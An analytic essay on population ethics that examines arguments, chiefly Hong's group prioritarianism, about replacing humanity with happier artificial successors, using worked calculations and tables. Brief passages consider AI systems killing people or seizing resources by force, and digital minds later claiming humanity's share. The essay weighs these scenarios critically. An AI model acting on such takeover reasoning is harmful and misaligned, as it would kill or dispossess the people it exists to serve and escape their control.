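One objection is that human imperfections may make our lives better, since an achievement means little if failure was impossible. Shiller agrees that obstacles can add to a life, but says designers could give artificial creatures whichever obstacles help them most. He thinks humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount of cancer and bad judgment already. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, and points out that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space.

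Shiller gives most attention to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people and that humanity has been terrible for the diversity of other species. He adds that if preserving our species still has value, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. But a world with small human communities is not a case of replacement, so if Shiller needs this concession to answer the objection, his argument supports greatly shrinking humanity rather than ending it.

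Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. They might deny that we can build artificial minds or know that we have built them, hold that humans have irreplaceable value, or think that we owe future generations very little. He deliberately avoids saying why we should care about future welfare, so whether the argument works depends partly on which theory of value is correct.

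### One human for ten super-beneficiaries

Hong (2024) wants humanity to survive. In *Group prioritarianism*, he restates the case for replacement to find a theory of value that avoids its conclusion. He assumes welfarism and consequentialism, although he regards neither as obviously true. People who believe in rights, or in values besides welfare, can already object to replacement. Hong thinks it would be a shame if they were humanity's only defenders, and possibly dangerous if welfarists told everyone that replacement was obligatory.

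He supposes that the resources for one happy human life could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. The same resources then yield 1,000 times as much welfare in total. Under his principle of Beneficent Replacement, swapping one happy human for ten such beings always improves the outcome, whoever else exists.

In a world of 100 happy humans, one swap leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, and a second leaves 98 humans and twenty super-beneficiaries. After 100 swaps, there are no humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries. "Better than" is transitive if, whenever B is better than A and C is better than B, C is better than A. If it is transitive and each swap is an improvement, the last world is better than the first and better than every mixture in between. Beneficent Replacement therefore implies that keeping even a small human population would be worse than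 replacing everyone.

The table follows the chain with humans at a welfare of 80 and successors at 8,000. (Apart from examples credited to someone else, the arithmetic from here to the end of the section is own working.)

| Swaps | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum of square roots | Total if welfare above 80 adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 80 | 894 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 87,920 | 807 | 1,780 | 8,720 |
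| 10 | 807,200 | 4,248 | 9,749 | 15,200 |
| 50 | 4,004,000 | 7,280 | 45,169 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 8,000,000 | 8,000 | 89,443 | 80,000 |

Denying that "better than" is always transitive, as some philosophers do, wouldn't help much here. Each theory in the table gives the first and last worlds a value directly, and the last is higher regardless of the steps between them. Because of the chain, people who think the final world is worse have to say that at least one of the 100 swaps isn't an improvement, and explain what is special about it.

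Egalitarians can reject Beneficent Replacement and still prefer complete replacement to the original human world. After one swap there are 990 pairs of a human and a successor, each with a welfare gap of 7,920, and the gaps add up to about 7.8 million. An egalitarian who subtracts at least 2% of that sum from total welfare will think the swap makes things worse. But after the last swap everyone is equally well off, and total welfare is 1,000 times higher than at the start.

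### Why giving priority to the worse off does not help

Under every version of g tried so far, a thousand happy successors were worth more than a hundred humans. A short proof based on Hong's argument shows that no increasing g can block his swap. Let w be the human's welfare, and let g(w), the human life's contribution to the value of the outcome, be greater than zero. Because 100w is more than w and g always increases,

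g(100w) > g(w)

so that

10·g(100w) > 10·g(w) > g(w)

The proof holds whether or not g is concave. However quickly the value of extra welfare falls, ten successors add more than ten times as much value as the human they replace. If each successor has welfare 8,000 and the human has 80, they add exactly 100 times as much when g is the square root. The bounded function w/(1+w) keeps the value of any one life below 1, but the ten successors still contribute about 10 in total, compared with 0.99 for the human.

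This is because the first 80 units of welfare in a successor's life add exactly as much value as the human's 80, and the other 7,920 add some further value. Prioritarianism can give those later units almost no value, but it can't give them negative value.

Priority matters when humans and successors already exist and compete for resources. With a bounded g such as w/(1+w), one more unit of welfare for a human at 30 outweighs any gain to a successor at 8,000, so a prioritarian could insist on feeding the humans before raising the successors' welfare further. But the same prioritarian would have to admit that a world with successors in place of those humans would have been better.

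Someone might go further and say that welfare has no value at all above the highest level a human can reach. Hong calls this view ad hoc, and even if it's right, the swap would still be an improvement if ten successors replaced each human, because ten beings at the maximum are better than one. Replacing a human already at the maximum with a single successor would make things neither better nor worse, and replacing ten such humans with one successor, however vast, would be a loss. But copying software is so easy that a shortage of successors seems unlikely.

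### Critical levels and averages

Under a critical-level view, each additional life has to clear a bar before it improves the outcome. Without any priority weighting, Hong's swap adds 999w units of welfare and nine extra individuals, so with a critical level of c, value changes by

999w − 9c

This is positive as long as c is below 111w. For a human with welfare 80, the swap would be a change for the worse only if the critical level exceeded 8,880, which is higher than the successors' welfare. With square roots, the critical level would have to exceed 121w, or 9,680.

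If c were as high as 9,000, every human life at 80 would lower the value of the world by 8,920. As Hong notes, the best thing humanity could do would then be to die out and leave nobody behind. If c were 100, replacement would still be a vast improvement, because the successors would be far above that level and even the happy humans would be below it.

Critical levels can still count against some AI futures, though not the one Hong describes. Robin Hanson has imagined an economy run by emulated human minds, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen points out that such lives would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If 80,000 units of welfare went to a million copies with 0.08 each, instead of ten successors with 8,000 each, a critical level of 1 would make the copies' existence a large loss. On this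 view, the value of replacing humanity depends on how long the successors live as well as how happy they are.

The average view has a similar weakness. Hong writes that it implies Beneficent Replacement because each swap raises average welfare. Each swap in his chain does, but his principle covers every population, and in some of them a swap lowers the average. For example, a being with a welfare of 1,000,000 and a human with a welfare of 1 have an average welfare of about 500,000. If ten beings at 100 each replace the human, the average drops to 91,000, so on this view the swap makes the outcome worse.

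A swap adds 111w units of welfare for each additional individual, so it raises the average whenever the average beforehand is below 111w. The average never exceeds 100w along Hong's chain, so every swap in the chain raises it. The threshold is also 111w for critical-level views. This is because, as Mogensen explains, the average view behaves roughly like a critical-level view when a very large population exists whatever we do, with the critical level set at that population's average.

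An average above 111w would require a universe full of beings who are far better off than humans. In that universe, the human lowers the average, so on the average view, removing the human without a replacement would be better than leaving things as they are. Supporters of the average view can avoid Beneficent Replacement in such cases, but they can't use those cases to defend humanity.

### Views that ask who is better off

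All the theories so far allow new happy lives to add value, and some treat them much like extra happiness for people who already exist. Person-affecting views deny that creating a happy life adds value in itself. According to a slogan associated with the philosopher Jan Narveson, we should be in favour of making people happy and neutral about making happy people. On that basis, creating ten blissful successors seems to add little value.

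Hong distinguishes strong and weak versions of the person-affecting view. On the strong version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, and worse only if it is worse for somebody. In a swap, the human never exists in one outcome and the successors never exist in the other. The successors aren't better off than they would have been, because otherwise they would never have existed. For the same reason, the human isn't worse off for never being born. On the strong view, the swap is therefore not an improvement, and Beneficent Replacement is false.

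This assumes that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. The philosopher Ingmar Persson disagrees. He thinks that people who never exist are merely possible beings, and that never existing is worse for them than a good life would be. *Persson's merely possible persons* replies that his argument is invalid, that some of its premises are false, and that even a repaired version is highly problematic. If Persson were right, ten successors would benefit from the swap and one human would lose, so the strong view could count the swap as an improvement.

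Suppose he is wrong. Hong shows that the strong view still can't count the outcomes before and after a swap as equally good. Let X1 be the world of 100 humans and X2 the world after one swap, with a new successor called Super Siri. Let X2+ be the same as X2 except that Super Siri is even happier. X2+ is better than X2, since it is better for her and worse for nobody. If X2 were exactly as good as X1, X2+ would therefore be better than X1. But on the strong view it can't be, because Super Siri doesn't exist in X1 and so nobody is better off in X2+ than in X1.

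The remaining possibility is that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Hong concludes that a strong person-affecting view in this setting must treat any two different populations as incomparable. This blocks the argument for replacement, but it also means that replacement is no worse than human survival. On this view, later humans who never exist lose nothing, and neither do successors who are never created, so neutrality about creating happy people must also apply to creating happy humans.

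The philosopher Ralf Bader has defended a theory on which only populations of different sizes are incomparable. It can't rank Hong's outcomes, since each swap replaces one individual with ten, but it can compare populations of equal size even if they contain entirely different people. Because it is a form of utilitarianism, it would presumably imply that replacing each human with a single happier successor is an improvement.

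Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives think that creating miserable ones makes the world worse. Mogensen shows that even on this view, adding a mixture of good and bad lives need not make things worse. The view might otherwise seem to favour replacement, because a human future would include some miserable lives, its happy lives would count for nothing, and the successors are all assumed to be happy. Mogensen's example starts with one person at welfare 5 and adds two people at 1, which is neutral. Changing the new people's welfare to −1 and 5 seems to be an improvement, because one gains 4 and the other loses only 2. The resulting world then can't be worse than the original, even though it has gained a miserable life and a happy one that was supposed to count for nothing.

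The strong view is harder to accept in Parfit's non-identity problem, which Hong presents with numbers. If the present generation conserves natural resources, both it and the future generation have a welfare of 100. If it exploits the resources, its welfare is 110 and the future generation's is 50. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people are born under each policy. The people at 50 can't complain that exploitation made them worse off, because their lives are worth living and they would never have existed under conservation. The strong view therefore implies that exploitation isn't worse than conservation, which most people find hard to believe.

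A weak person-affecting view avoids this result by treating effects on particular people as one consideration among several. Conservation can then be better overall because total and average welfare are higher, even though it benefits no individual in the future generation. But on this view, replacement might also be better than human survival because of the successors' enormous welfare, even if it is no improvement for anyone in particular.

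The conservation case therefore supports Shiller's argument more than it might seem to. Anyone who thinks we should conserve resources so that different and happier people will exist accepts that happier individuals can make the future better even if they are no better off than they would otherwise have been. A critic could reply that both future generations in Parfit's case are human, and that choosing between human populations is unlike choosing whether there will be humans at all. But the critic would then have to explain why it matters whether the happier individuals are human, and couldn't do so by appealing to welfare or to the identities of particular people.

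### The losses of people already alive

In Hong's comparisons, the human in one outcome is absent from the other. But billions of people are already alive, and many of them would die early if AI systems took their resources by force. Under ordinary prioritarianism, these deaths are losses, and the deaths of the young get extra weight. If a year of good life is one unit of welfare and g is the square root, ten more years add 1.3 to the value of a life that would otherwise end at 10, but less than 0.6 to one that would otherwise end at 70.

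These losses are small compared with the gains. Suppose a full life is worth 80 and somebody dies at 30. The value of that person's life falls from 8.9 to 5.5, a loss of about 3.5. Ten successors at 8,000 each add 894, more than 250 times as much. If the freed resources supported only one successor, it would still add 89. Changing g can't reverse the result for ten successors, because an early death removes at most the value of one good life, and the ten successors add more than ten times that.

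Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, discusses a case he calls Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new ones, such as sentient machines, so that the future contains more total well-being, even if only slightly more. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, and Knutsson thinks his discussion carries over well to prioritarianism. He is defending negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Critics have long objected that this view implies we should destroy the world, and he replies that their own theories can also imply that we should kill everybody.

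Utilitarians have several answers to smaller cases of this kind, and Knutsson considers whether they work for replacement. One answer is that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. That is plausible here, since a war against humanity would cause immense suffering and might fail or leave successors with terrible lives. But this answer makes the objection to killing depend on practical difficulties, which a sufficiently capable AI system might overcome.

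Supporters of replacement usually imagine a gentler process. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes for a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot" and asks why we wouldn't step down in favour of better beings. Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö recommends killing anyone to bring this about, and suggests that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind. Shiller's proposal also excludes killing, and his principle applies only when the present generation would sacrifice comparatively little.

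This preference is hard to justify by adding up the value of everybody's life. Suppose that the 30-year-old lives to 80 and has no children. Compared with a painless early death, this adds about 3.5 to the value of the outcome. But the person also uses resources for another 50 years, or five-eighths of a human lifetime. If those resources could sustain successors instead, they would support about six successor lives, with a total value of roughly 560. A total prioritarian who looks only at outcomes should then rank a quick, painless killing above a gradual, voluntary extinction.

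This result depends on the resources people use being scarce. If a shortage of chips limited the number of successors, letting people live out their lives might take nothing from the successors, and killing them would clearly be worse. Otherwise, the objection to killing has to come from outside the ranking of outcomes. Most people would say that killing violates the victims' rights, however much good it does for others, and a prioritarian who isn't a consequentialist can agree.

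Person-affecting views seem better suited to condemning the killing, because it is plainly worse for the people who die, but incomparability is a problem for these views too. In one of Mogensen's examples, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Giving them 4 each would be better than that, since it is more equal and their total welfare is higher. The outcome with both at 4 therefore can't be worse than Afryea alone at 5, even though she has lost a unit of welfare and adding Beom-seok was supposed to be neutral. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because a neutral addition can combine with something bad to produce an outcome that is not worse overall.

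Creating successors could likewise keep early deaths from making an outcome worse. If any two different populations are incomparable, a world in which AI systems kill everyone and create happy successors is not worse than one in which those people live on and no successors ever exist. Defenders of the strong view would surely want to condemn the killing, but they would have to do so on grounds other than which outcome is better.

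Universal, voluntary childlessness involves no early deaths, but it might still make the last generation worse off. Some people would miss having children, and others might lose hope if they knew that humanity was ending. Shiller thinks they need not despair or be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. If their welfare still fell from 80 to 70, the loss would be about 0.6 per person, measured by the square root of welfare.

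Shiller's proposal would be hard to carry out because he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. If even a modest community kept having them, humanity would continue, and ending it would require the force he rules out. If everyone did choose to stop, and the last generation lived long and contented lives, then under ordinary prioritarianism there would be no loss to anyone who ever lived. The only human welfare missing would be that of later generations, and each of those lives would count for less than a tenth as much as the ten successors that replaced it.

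## Group prioritarianism and the size of the loss

Hong thinks ordinary prioritarianism can't defend humanity because it applies only to individuals. His view is group prioritarianism, on which a group's combined welfare also matters and benefits to worse-off groups count for more. As a group, humanity could end up much worse off than its successors even if every human who ever lived had a good life.

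### Three cases about groups

Hong supports this with three cases. In Job Offer, two equally qualified and equally well-off people, A and B, apply for the same job and would benefit equally from it. A belongs to a historically privileged group and B to a historically marginalised one. Utilitarians and ordinary prioritarians have to be indifferent between them, but Hong suggests that hiring B might do more good, because it also benefits the worse-off group.

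In real life, hiring B could also help other people, for example by weakening a prejudice or giving younger members of the group a role model. A utilitarian can count these benefits. Hong didn't rule them out in a 2023 draft, which he posted under the initials FSH, but in the published version he stipulates that nobody else benefits. It is hard to know how many people would still prefer B if they really believed this.

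*Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs* (2020), a paper on austerity and health, describes the more usual view of groups. Standard theories, including prioritarianism, apply to how much each individual has, and groups mainly help to explain why some individuals have less. On this view, B's background is a reason to suspect that B is worse off than A, but it is irrelevant if we already know that they are equally well off. Job Offer therefore supports priority for groups only if we still prefer B under Hong's stipulations.

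In Save the Polar Bears, a nature preserve would let 100 bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each. A mall on the same land would give one extra unit each to 1,000 humans, who are already much better off, and all the bears would be gone. The mall would produce twice as much extra welfare, 1,000 units against 500, but many people would choose the preserve.

Hong grants that ordinary prioritarianism might support this choice, and it does so easily. (The calculations in this section are this report's own, except for results credited to Hong.) If the humans start at 50 and a year's welfare is treated as a whole life's, then using square roots, the preserve adds 224 units of value and the mall adds 70. This supports the choice without appealing to the welfare of bears as a group. Another possible explanation is that the loss of a species is bad in itself. People also regret the extinction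 of a rare orchid, which has no welfare, so group welfare can't fully explain why extinction bothers them.

In Reparations, two groups are equally well off today, but one oppressed the other in the past, and the oppressed group had much less welfare as a result. Hong suggests that moving some welfare to the oppressed group would make things better, even if the total stayed the same. If everyone alive now has the same lifetime welfare, ordinary prioritarians can't agree with Hong.

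The obvious rival explanation is that one group wronged the other and owes it something. To separate the two explanations, suppose that a drought caused the past hardship instead. The group totals are the same as before, so group prioritarianism implies that the same transfer would be an improvement. But the case for the transfer now looks much weaker, which suggests that the original intuition was mostly about injustice. (Whether welfare from the distant past should count at all is a further problem for the view.)

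Hong knows that others would explain his cases by appeal to diversity, biodiversity or justice. He argues that group welfare explains them all in a single way that a welfarist can accept. A single explanation is attractive, but group welfare doesn't explain the orchid case and gives a doubtful result in the drought case. Job Offer is probably his best case, though intuitions about it are the least firm.

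### The formula and the best division

For a world with two groups, Hong's formula is

O = g(successors' total welfare) + g(humans' total welfare)

where O is the value of the outcome. The formula looks like ordinary prioritarianism, but g now applies to totals. With square roots, a thousand successors with a welfare of 100 each therefore contribute 316 instead of 10,000, the same as a single mind with all of their welfare. Group prioritarians in effect value the whole successor population as though it were one vast mind.

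The proof that ten successors always outweigh one human does not apply to Hong's version of prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarianism counts each new successor's welfare from the bottom of g, where the curve is steepest. Hong's version adds it to the successors' total, which may already be so large that the curve is nearly flat. If the successors already have enough welfare, ten more of them can add less value than one more human.

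To find the best division, let x be the percentage of all resources that goes to humans. One percent of the resources yields one unit of welfare if humans use it and 1,000 units if successors do, so the efficiency ratio k is 1,000. With square roots, the value of the outcome is

O = √(1000(100 − x)) + √x

Increasing the humans' share, x, adds value at the rate 1/(2√x) and removes value at the rate √1000/(2√(100 − x)). The best division makes these rates equal, so (100 − x)/x = 1000. Humans then get x = 100/1001, or about 0.1% of the total, and successors get the rest. Hong reports the same figure, which he found with a short computer program.

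At that point the successors have a million times as much welfare as the humans. The square-root curve is therefore a thousand times steeper for the humans, which exactly cancels the successors' thousandfold advantage in efficiency.

How much a tenth of a percent would leave for humans depends on the total resources. If the resources could sustain ten billion humans, the ideal human population would be about ten million, and Hong's swaps of one human for ten successors would improve the outcome until only ten million humans were left. If the resources were those of the whole Milky Way, with its hundred billion or more stars, humans would keep at least a hundred million stars and be vastly richer than they are now.

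In a small enough world, the view favors replacing every human. In Hong's universe of 100 humans, the ideal share is a tenth of a human, and replacing the last human raises the value of the outcome from 315.6 to 316.2. With square roots and k = 1,000, keeping one human is better than keeping none only if there is room for more than 250. Since Beneficent Replacement covers every population, its failure in larger worlds is enough to make it false, as Hong claims.

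The choice of g changes the result a great deal. With the natural logarithm, the value of the outcome is ln(1000(100 − x)) + ln(x). The successors' efficiency only adds a constant, ln(1000), so it doesn't affect the best division, which is half each. Hong gives this figure too. The table compares a few divisions and includes ln(1+w), which is 0 when welfare is 0.

| Humans' share | g = √w | g = ln(w) | g = ln(1+w) |
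|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (replacement) | 316.23 | Minus infinity | 11.51 |
| 0.1% | 316.39 | 9.21 | 11.61 |
| 1% | 315.64 | 11.50 | 12.20 |
| 50% | 230.68 | 14.73 | 14.75 |
| 100% (humans only) | 10 | Minus infinity | 4.62 |

The results in the square-root column make the view harder to use in humanity's defence. Replacement scores lower than the ideal mixture, but higher than any mixture in which humans get more than about 0.4% of the resources. On this view, if humans kept 1%, the outcome would be worse than if they had all disappeared.

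In these results, a group's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare. Hong writes in the published paper that not much depends on whether this is a plain sum or a prioritarian one, though he leaned towards the prioritarian sum in the draft. The choice makes some difference. If we take the square root of each individual's welfare before adding, ten successors count for 100 times as much as one human instead of 1,000 times, and the ideal human share rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The draft also mentions the option of using average welfare, in which case one happy human would be enough to keep humanity's contribution to the outcome at its full value.

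### The 99.99% compromise

Hong writes that if successors were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, using square roots would give humans 0.01% of the resources, "just as Bostrom and Shulman (2020) guesstimated". The figure is in their paper, but they reached it differently.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian should regard the split as about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, the split might be more than 90% as desirable as giving everything to humans, because an economy with digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's, and 0.01% of it would still be a fortune.

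They conclude that it looks attractive, in advance, to make both extremes less likely and the compromise more likely. They suggest someone might favor this because it hedges against error in one's own moral theory, because it reflects the variety of moral views people hold, or because it makes sense for parties who would otherwise fight. None of these reasons involves a special concern for worse-off groups. The total utilitarian in their example still thinks giving humans nothing would be slightly better.

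Shulman and Bostrom's argument depends on human wants leveling off, since people with a ten-thousandth of an astronomical fortune have nearly everything they could use, while Hong's depends on the moral value of a group's welfare leveling off. The two arguments give matching shares at k = 10,000 only by coincidence, because they respond differently to changes in k. If successors were a million times as efficient as humans, Hong's ideal human share with square roots would shrink to 0.0001%. The compromise could stay at 0.01%, because that share would satisfy humans just as well as before and the utilitarian would still give up only a ten-thousandth of the total.

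Shulman and Bostrom expect such a future to be easier to describe than to maintain. Digital minds would outnumber and outpace humans, and might later claim the human share. One suggestion is to ensure that most digital minds are happy and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their own successors. Building minds with that preference raises a separate moral question. Shulman and Bostrom think it could be defensible, and compare the human share to the expensive support societies already give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

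AI Frontiers objects that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. This is correct about total utilitarianism. But if we just compare scores, group prioritarianism with square roots also favors the AIs, because a world with only AI successors scores 316 and a world with only humans scores 10. Hong denies that these two worlds can be compared, which is the only way he can avoid this result.

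### From almost nothing to 97%

The square root and the logarithm belong to a family of functions that economists often use to measure inequality, following work by Anthony Atkinson in 1970. For any positive number γ other than 1,

g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The number γ sets how quickly the value of extra welfare falls as welfare rises. At γ = 0 it doesn't fall at all, and the view reduces to adding up welfare. At γ = 0.5 the formula gives twice the square root of welfare, which ranks outcomes exactly as the square root does. At γ = 1 the logarithm of welfare replaces the formula.

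The slope of g at w is w^(−γ). Let the humans have resources x and the successors y. An extra unit of resources adds x^(−γ) if humans get it and k·(ky)^(−γ) if successors do. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

x/y = k^((γ−1)/γ)

When γ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the more efficient group should get more resources. Above 1, the less efficient group should get more, since it needs more resources to reach any given level of welfare. With γ = 2 and k = 1,000, humans should get √1000, or about 32, times as much as the successors, which is 97% of all resources. As γ grows without limit, the human share approaches 99.9%, where the two groups have equal total welfare.

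Hong writes that group prioritarianism gives priority to groups that use resources less efficiently. If he means that these groups should get more resources, the claim holds only for γ above 1, and not for either of the functions he uses.

### How much replacement would cost

The same family shows how much worse replacement would be than the best mixture. One measure is the percentage of value lost. With square roots, the best mixture scores 316.39 and replacement scores 316.23, a loss of 0.16, or 0.05%.

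Percentages of value are a slightly suspect measure, because adding the same constant to the value of every outcome would change the percentages without changing the ranking. Resources are a firmer measure. Suppose humans and successors could live together only by permanently giving up some of their resources, for instance to keep the peace. We can then ask how much they could give up before their shared world was no better than one in which the successors replaced humanity and kept all the resources.

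| γ | Humans' best share | Value forgone by replacement | Resources worth giving up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no priority) | 0% | None | None |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 29% | 97% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | No limit | Anything short of everything |
| 2 | 97% | No limit | Anything short of everything |

Group prioritarians who use square roots can truthfully say that humanity's end would make the world worse. But if keeping humans wasted more than a thousandth of the universe's resources, they would have to prefer replacement. A loss this small would rarely affect a decision, since almost any practical difficulty could outweigh it. The loss also shrinks as successors become more efficient, to about 0.005% of the value at k = 10,000.

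When human welfare is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite amount of successor welfare can make up for its absence. This values the wrong thing, even though it seems to be what a defender of humanity would want. If we measure welfare in good human lives, a fall in population from ten billion to one is a loss of about 23 units of value on the logarithmic scale. If the last person then goes too, the further loss is infinite. It is very hard to believe that losing the last human would be infinitely worse than losing all the others.

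The logarithm also gives a value of minus infinity to a world of humans alone, if we count the successors as a group with zero welfare. Failing to create successors would then be as bad as losing humanity. Hong can avoid this conclusion because he limits which worlds can be compared.

Some philosophers might welcome an infinite penalty. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes that people should give more weight to the welfare of those they are more closely connected to, and has an optional prioritarian version with a free parameter like γ. Its example is a person with a spouse and a newly made AI assistant that has a complete backup. Only the assistant can be restored, so the parameter can vary with how irreplaceable each individual is. At the extreme, no finite windfall for well-off individuals compensates for destroying an irreplaceable one. The drawback is that society's exclusive priority becomes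 helping whichever irreplaceable person is worst off. An infinite penalty for the end of humanity has a similar drawback, because any reduction in the risk of extinction, however tiny, would justify any finite sacrifice by the successors.

Some functions, such as ln(1+w), make the loss large but finite. With that function and welfare in the units of the first table, replacement forgoes 22% of the value of the best mixture, and avoiding replacement is worth giving up 81% of all resources. But the result depends on the units. If humans using all the resources would produce 800 billion units of welfare, as ten billion people at 80 each would, the forgone value rises to 43%.

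A function with an upper limit also gives a finite loss. Stroppa proposed such functions for individuals, to stop one vast mind from outweighing many others. If we apply w/(1+w) to the two groups' totals, in the units of the first table, humans should get 97% of the resources, and replacement loses almost exactly half of the attainable value. Each group can contribute at most 1, so losing either one removes about the same amount of value. Stroppa's Absolute Priority Condition then also applies to groups, so once the successors are close enough to the limit, a trivial benefit to humanity outweighs any benefit to them.

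### Whether anything fixes g

Hong describes his theory as a sketch of a family of views and leaves g open. Searches up to October 2026 found no published reply to his paper, but other writers on prioritarianism have faced the same problem with individuals.

The definition of prioritarianism allows any increasing, concave g, so it doesn't determine how concave g should be. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) even counts a straight line as concave, which makes total utilitarianism a limiting case. We could also require that doubling everyone's welfare in both of two outcomes never changes which is better. This is plausible, since otherwise the ranking could depend on the unit we measure welfare in. The requirement restricts g to Atkinson's family but allows every value of γ.

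Hong's own cases don't require enough priority to protect humanity either. Save the Polar Bears is the only one with numbers, and very little priority is enough to get the result he wants. Suppose that humanity's total is 400 billion units a year, or eight billion people at 50 each. Even with γ = 0.1, the preserve adds 298 units of value and the mall adds 69. In a world with successors, the same γ would give humans a 10⁻²⁷ share of the resources, which is less than one person's worth unless the resources could sustain more than 10²⁷ humans.

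Inferring g from small, everyday judgements is risky. In *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* (2023), the philosophers Nebel and Stefánsson prove that a reasonable dislike of small inequalities commits prioritarians to an extreme dislike of large ones. They use a method that the economist Matthew Rabin developed for attitudes to risk.

Suppose it would be worse overall if one of two equally well-off people lost a year of good life so that the other could gain 1.1 years. This is a mild priority, and someone might accept it however well off the two people are. But then the slope of g must fall by at least an eleventh with every 2.1 years of additional welfare. Amounts that shrink at this rate have a finite sum, so there is a ceiling on the value of any gain, even an infinite one. In the other direction, the slope rises just as fast, and the value lost when someone loses 17 years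 exceeds that ceiling. Someone who accepts the modest view about single years must therefore hold that nobody should lose 17 years for the sake of any gain to an equally well-off person, not even a million years.

Atkinson's functions avoid this because they don't support the mild judgement at higher levels of welfare. The square root function supports it only for people with less than about 5.5 years of good life, and the function with γ = 2 supports it only for people with less than 22 years. So a prioritarian who wants moderate conclusions about large gains can't also keep the modest priority between people with normal lifespans.

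PhilEvents' lecture announcement *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* (2021) puts the problem in terms of generations. A near-future generation could, at very little loss to itself, make an investment that enormously benefits a far-future generation that would otherwise be equally well off. Most people presumably think the investment would make things better, as long as the earlier generation still lived well. But if g has a low enough ceiling, the investment might not count as an improvement.

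The same mathematics applies if the two parties are groups and g takes their totals. A ceiling on g makes the loss large, which someone who wants to protect humanity might welcome. But the ceiling would also apply to conflicts between human groups and to sacrifices for future generations, where extreme priority looks like a mistake.

The remaining option is to choose γ so that replacement comes out as bad as one already thinks it is. Hong similarly takes it as a fixed point that sacrificing all of humanity to a utility monster would be wrong. Adjusting a theory to fit firm judgements is common and legitimate in philosophy, but a γ chosen this way can't be evidence that the loss is large. Someone who thinks humanity's end would hardly matter could choose 0.5 with equal justification.

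Anyone who chooses γ to suit humanity should also consider what it implies for other groups. With the logarithm, humans get half the resources because there are only two groups. If polar bears are a third group, each gets a third, and if there are a thousand groups, humans are back at 0.1%. With γ = 2, a species that gets only a hundredth as much welfare as humans from the same resources should receive ten times as many resources as humans.

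## What makes humanity a group, and which worlds can be compared

Hong's calculations treat humans as one group and successors as another. Dividing the same individuals differently changes how much humans should get, sometimes enormously. Group prioritarianism also needs a way to compare worlds that contain different groups, and the rule Hong chooses leaves his view with no objection to some forms of replacement. (The calculations in this section are own working, except for results credited to someone else.)

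### Counting the groups

If each individual counts as a group of one, each group's total welfare is one individual's welfare, so the formula sums g(welfare) over individuals. This is ordinary prioritarianism, on which ten happy successors always outweigh the human they replace.

Now suppose that all humans and successors belong to a single group. The value of an outcome is then g of everyone's combined welfare. Since g always increases, the outcome with the larger total is always better, as on the total view. Hong points out both results. He adds that combining the members' welfare differently could make the single-group version match another standard theory, but successors would still get everything.

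Between these extremes, humans could be one group and successors could form n groups, each k times as efficient as humans. With square roots, successors who split resources y evenly among their groups contribute n·√(ky/n) = √(nky), the same as one group that is n times as efficient. Humans' optimal share of resources therefore falls from 1/(1+k) to 1/(1+nk). With the logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so humans get 1/(n+1). With Atkinson's function at γ = 2, humans get 1/(1+n/√k). The table uses k = 1,000.

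| Successor groups | Humans' best share, g = √w | g = ln(w) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.003% |

Even a steeply concave g protects humanity only if the successors form few groups. Dividing humanity into more groups protects it more. If humans formed 200 groups and the successors formed one, humans would get 17% of the resources with a square-root g and 99.5% with a logarithmic g.

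Hong can't easily treat humanity as a single group, because Job Offer and Reparations both depend on groups within it. But one person can belong to a marginalised minority, a large country and humanity at once. Hong's formula covers two groups with no members in common, and he gives no rule for groups that overlap. If a person's welfare counts towards the total of every group they belong to, benefits to people in many small groups become especially valuable. If it counts only towards their smallest group, the formula no longer includes humanity as a group, and humanity's end matters only as the end of many smaller groups.

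### Which groups matter

Hong doesn't offer a full theory of which groups matter morally, but he suggests as a rule of thumb that the features that define a relevant group should help explain very large differences in welfare. Race and gender pass this test wherever people fare much worse because of them. The number of hairs on someone's head and having a surname that begins with K don't. The difference between humans and successors passes easily, since successors are by assumption capable of far more welfare.

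Hong doesn't think a group has to pass the test to matter. He thinks Cantonese speakers in China could have some claim to their own schools and news channels, even though they may be about as well off as other Chinese people. He also thinks that if humans became a minority among AI systems with only human levels of welfare, humans should have some priority, for instance in getting planets they could live on.

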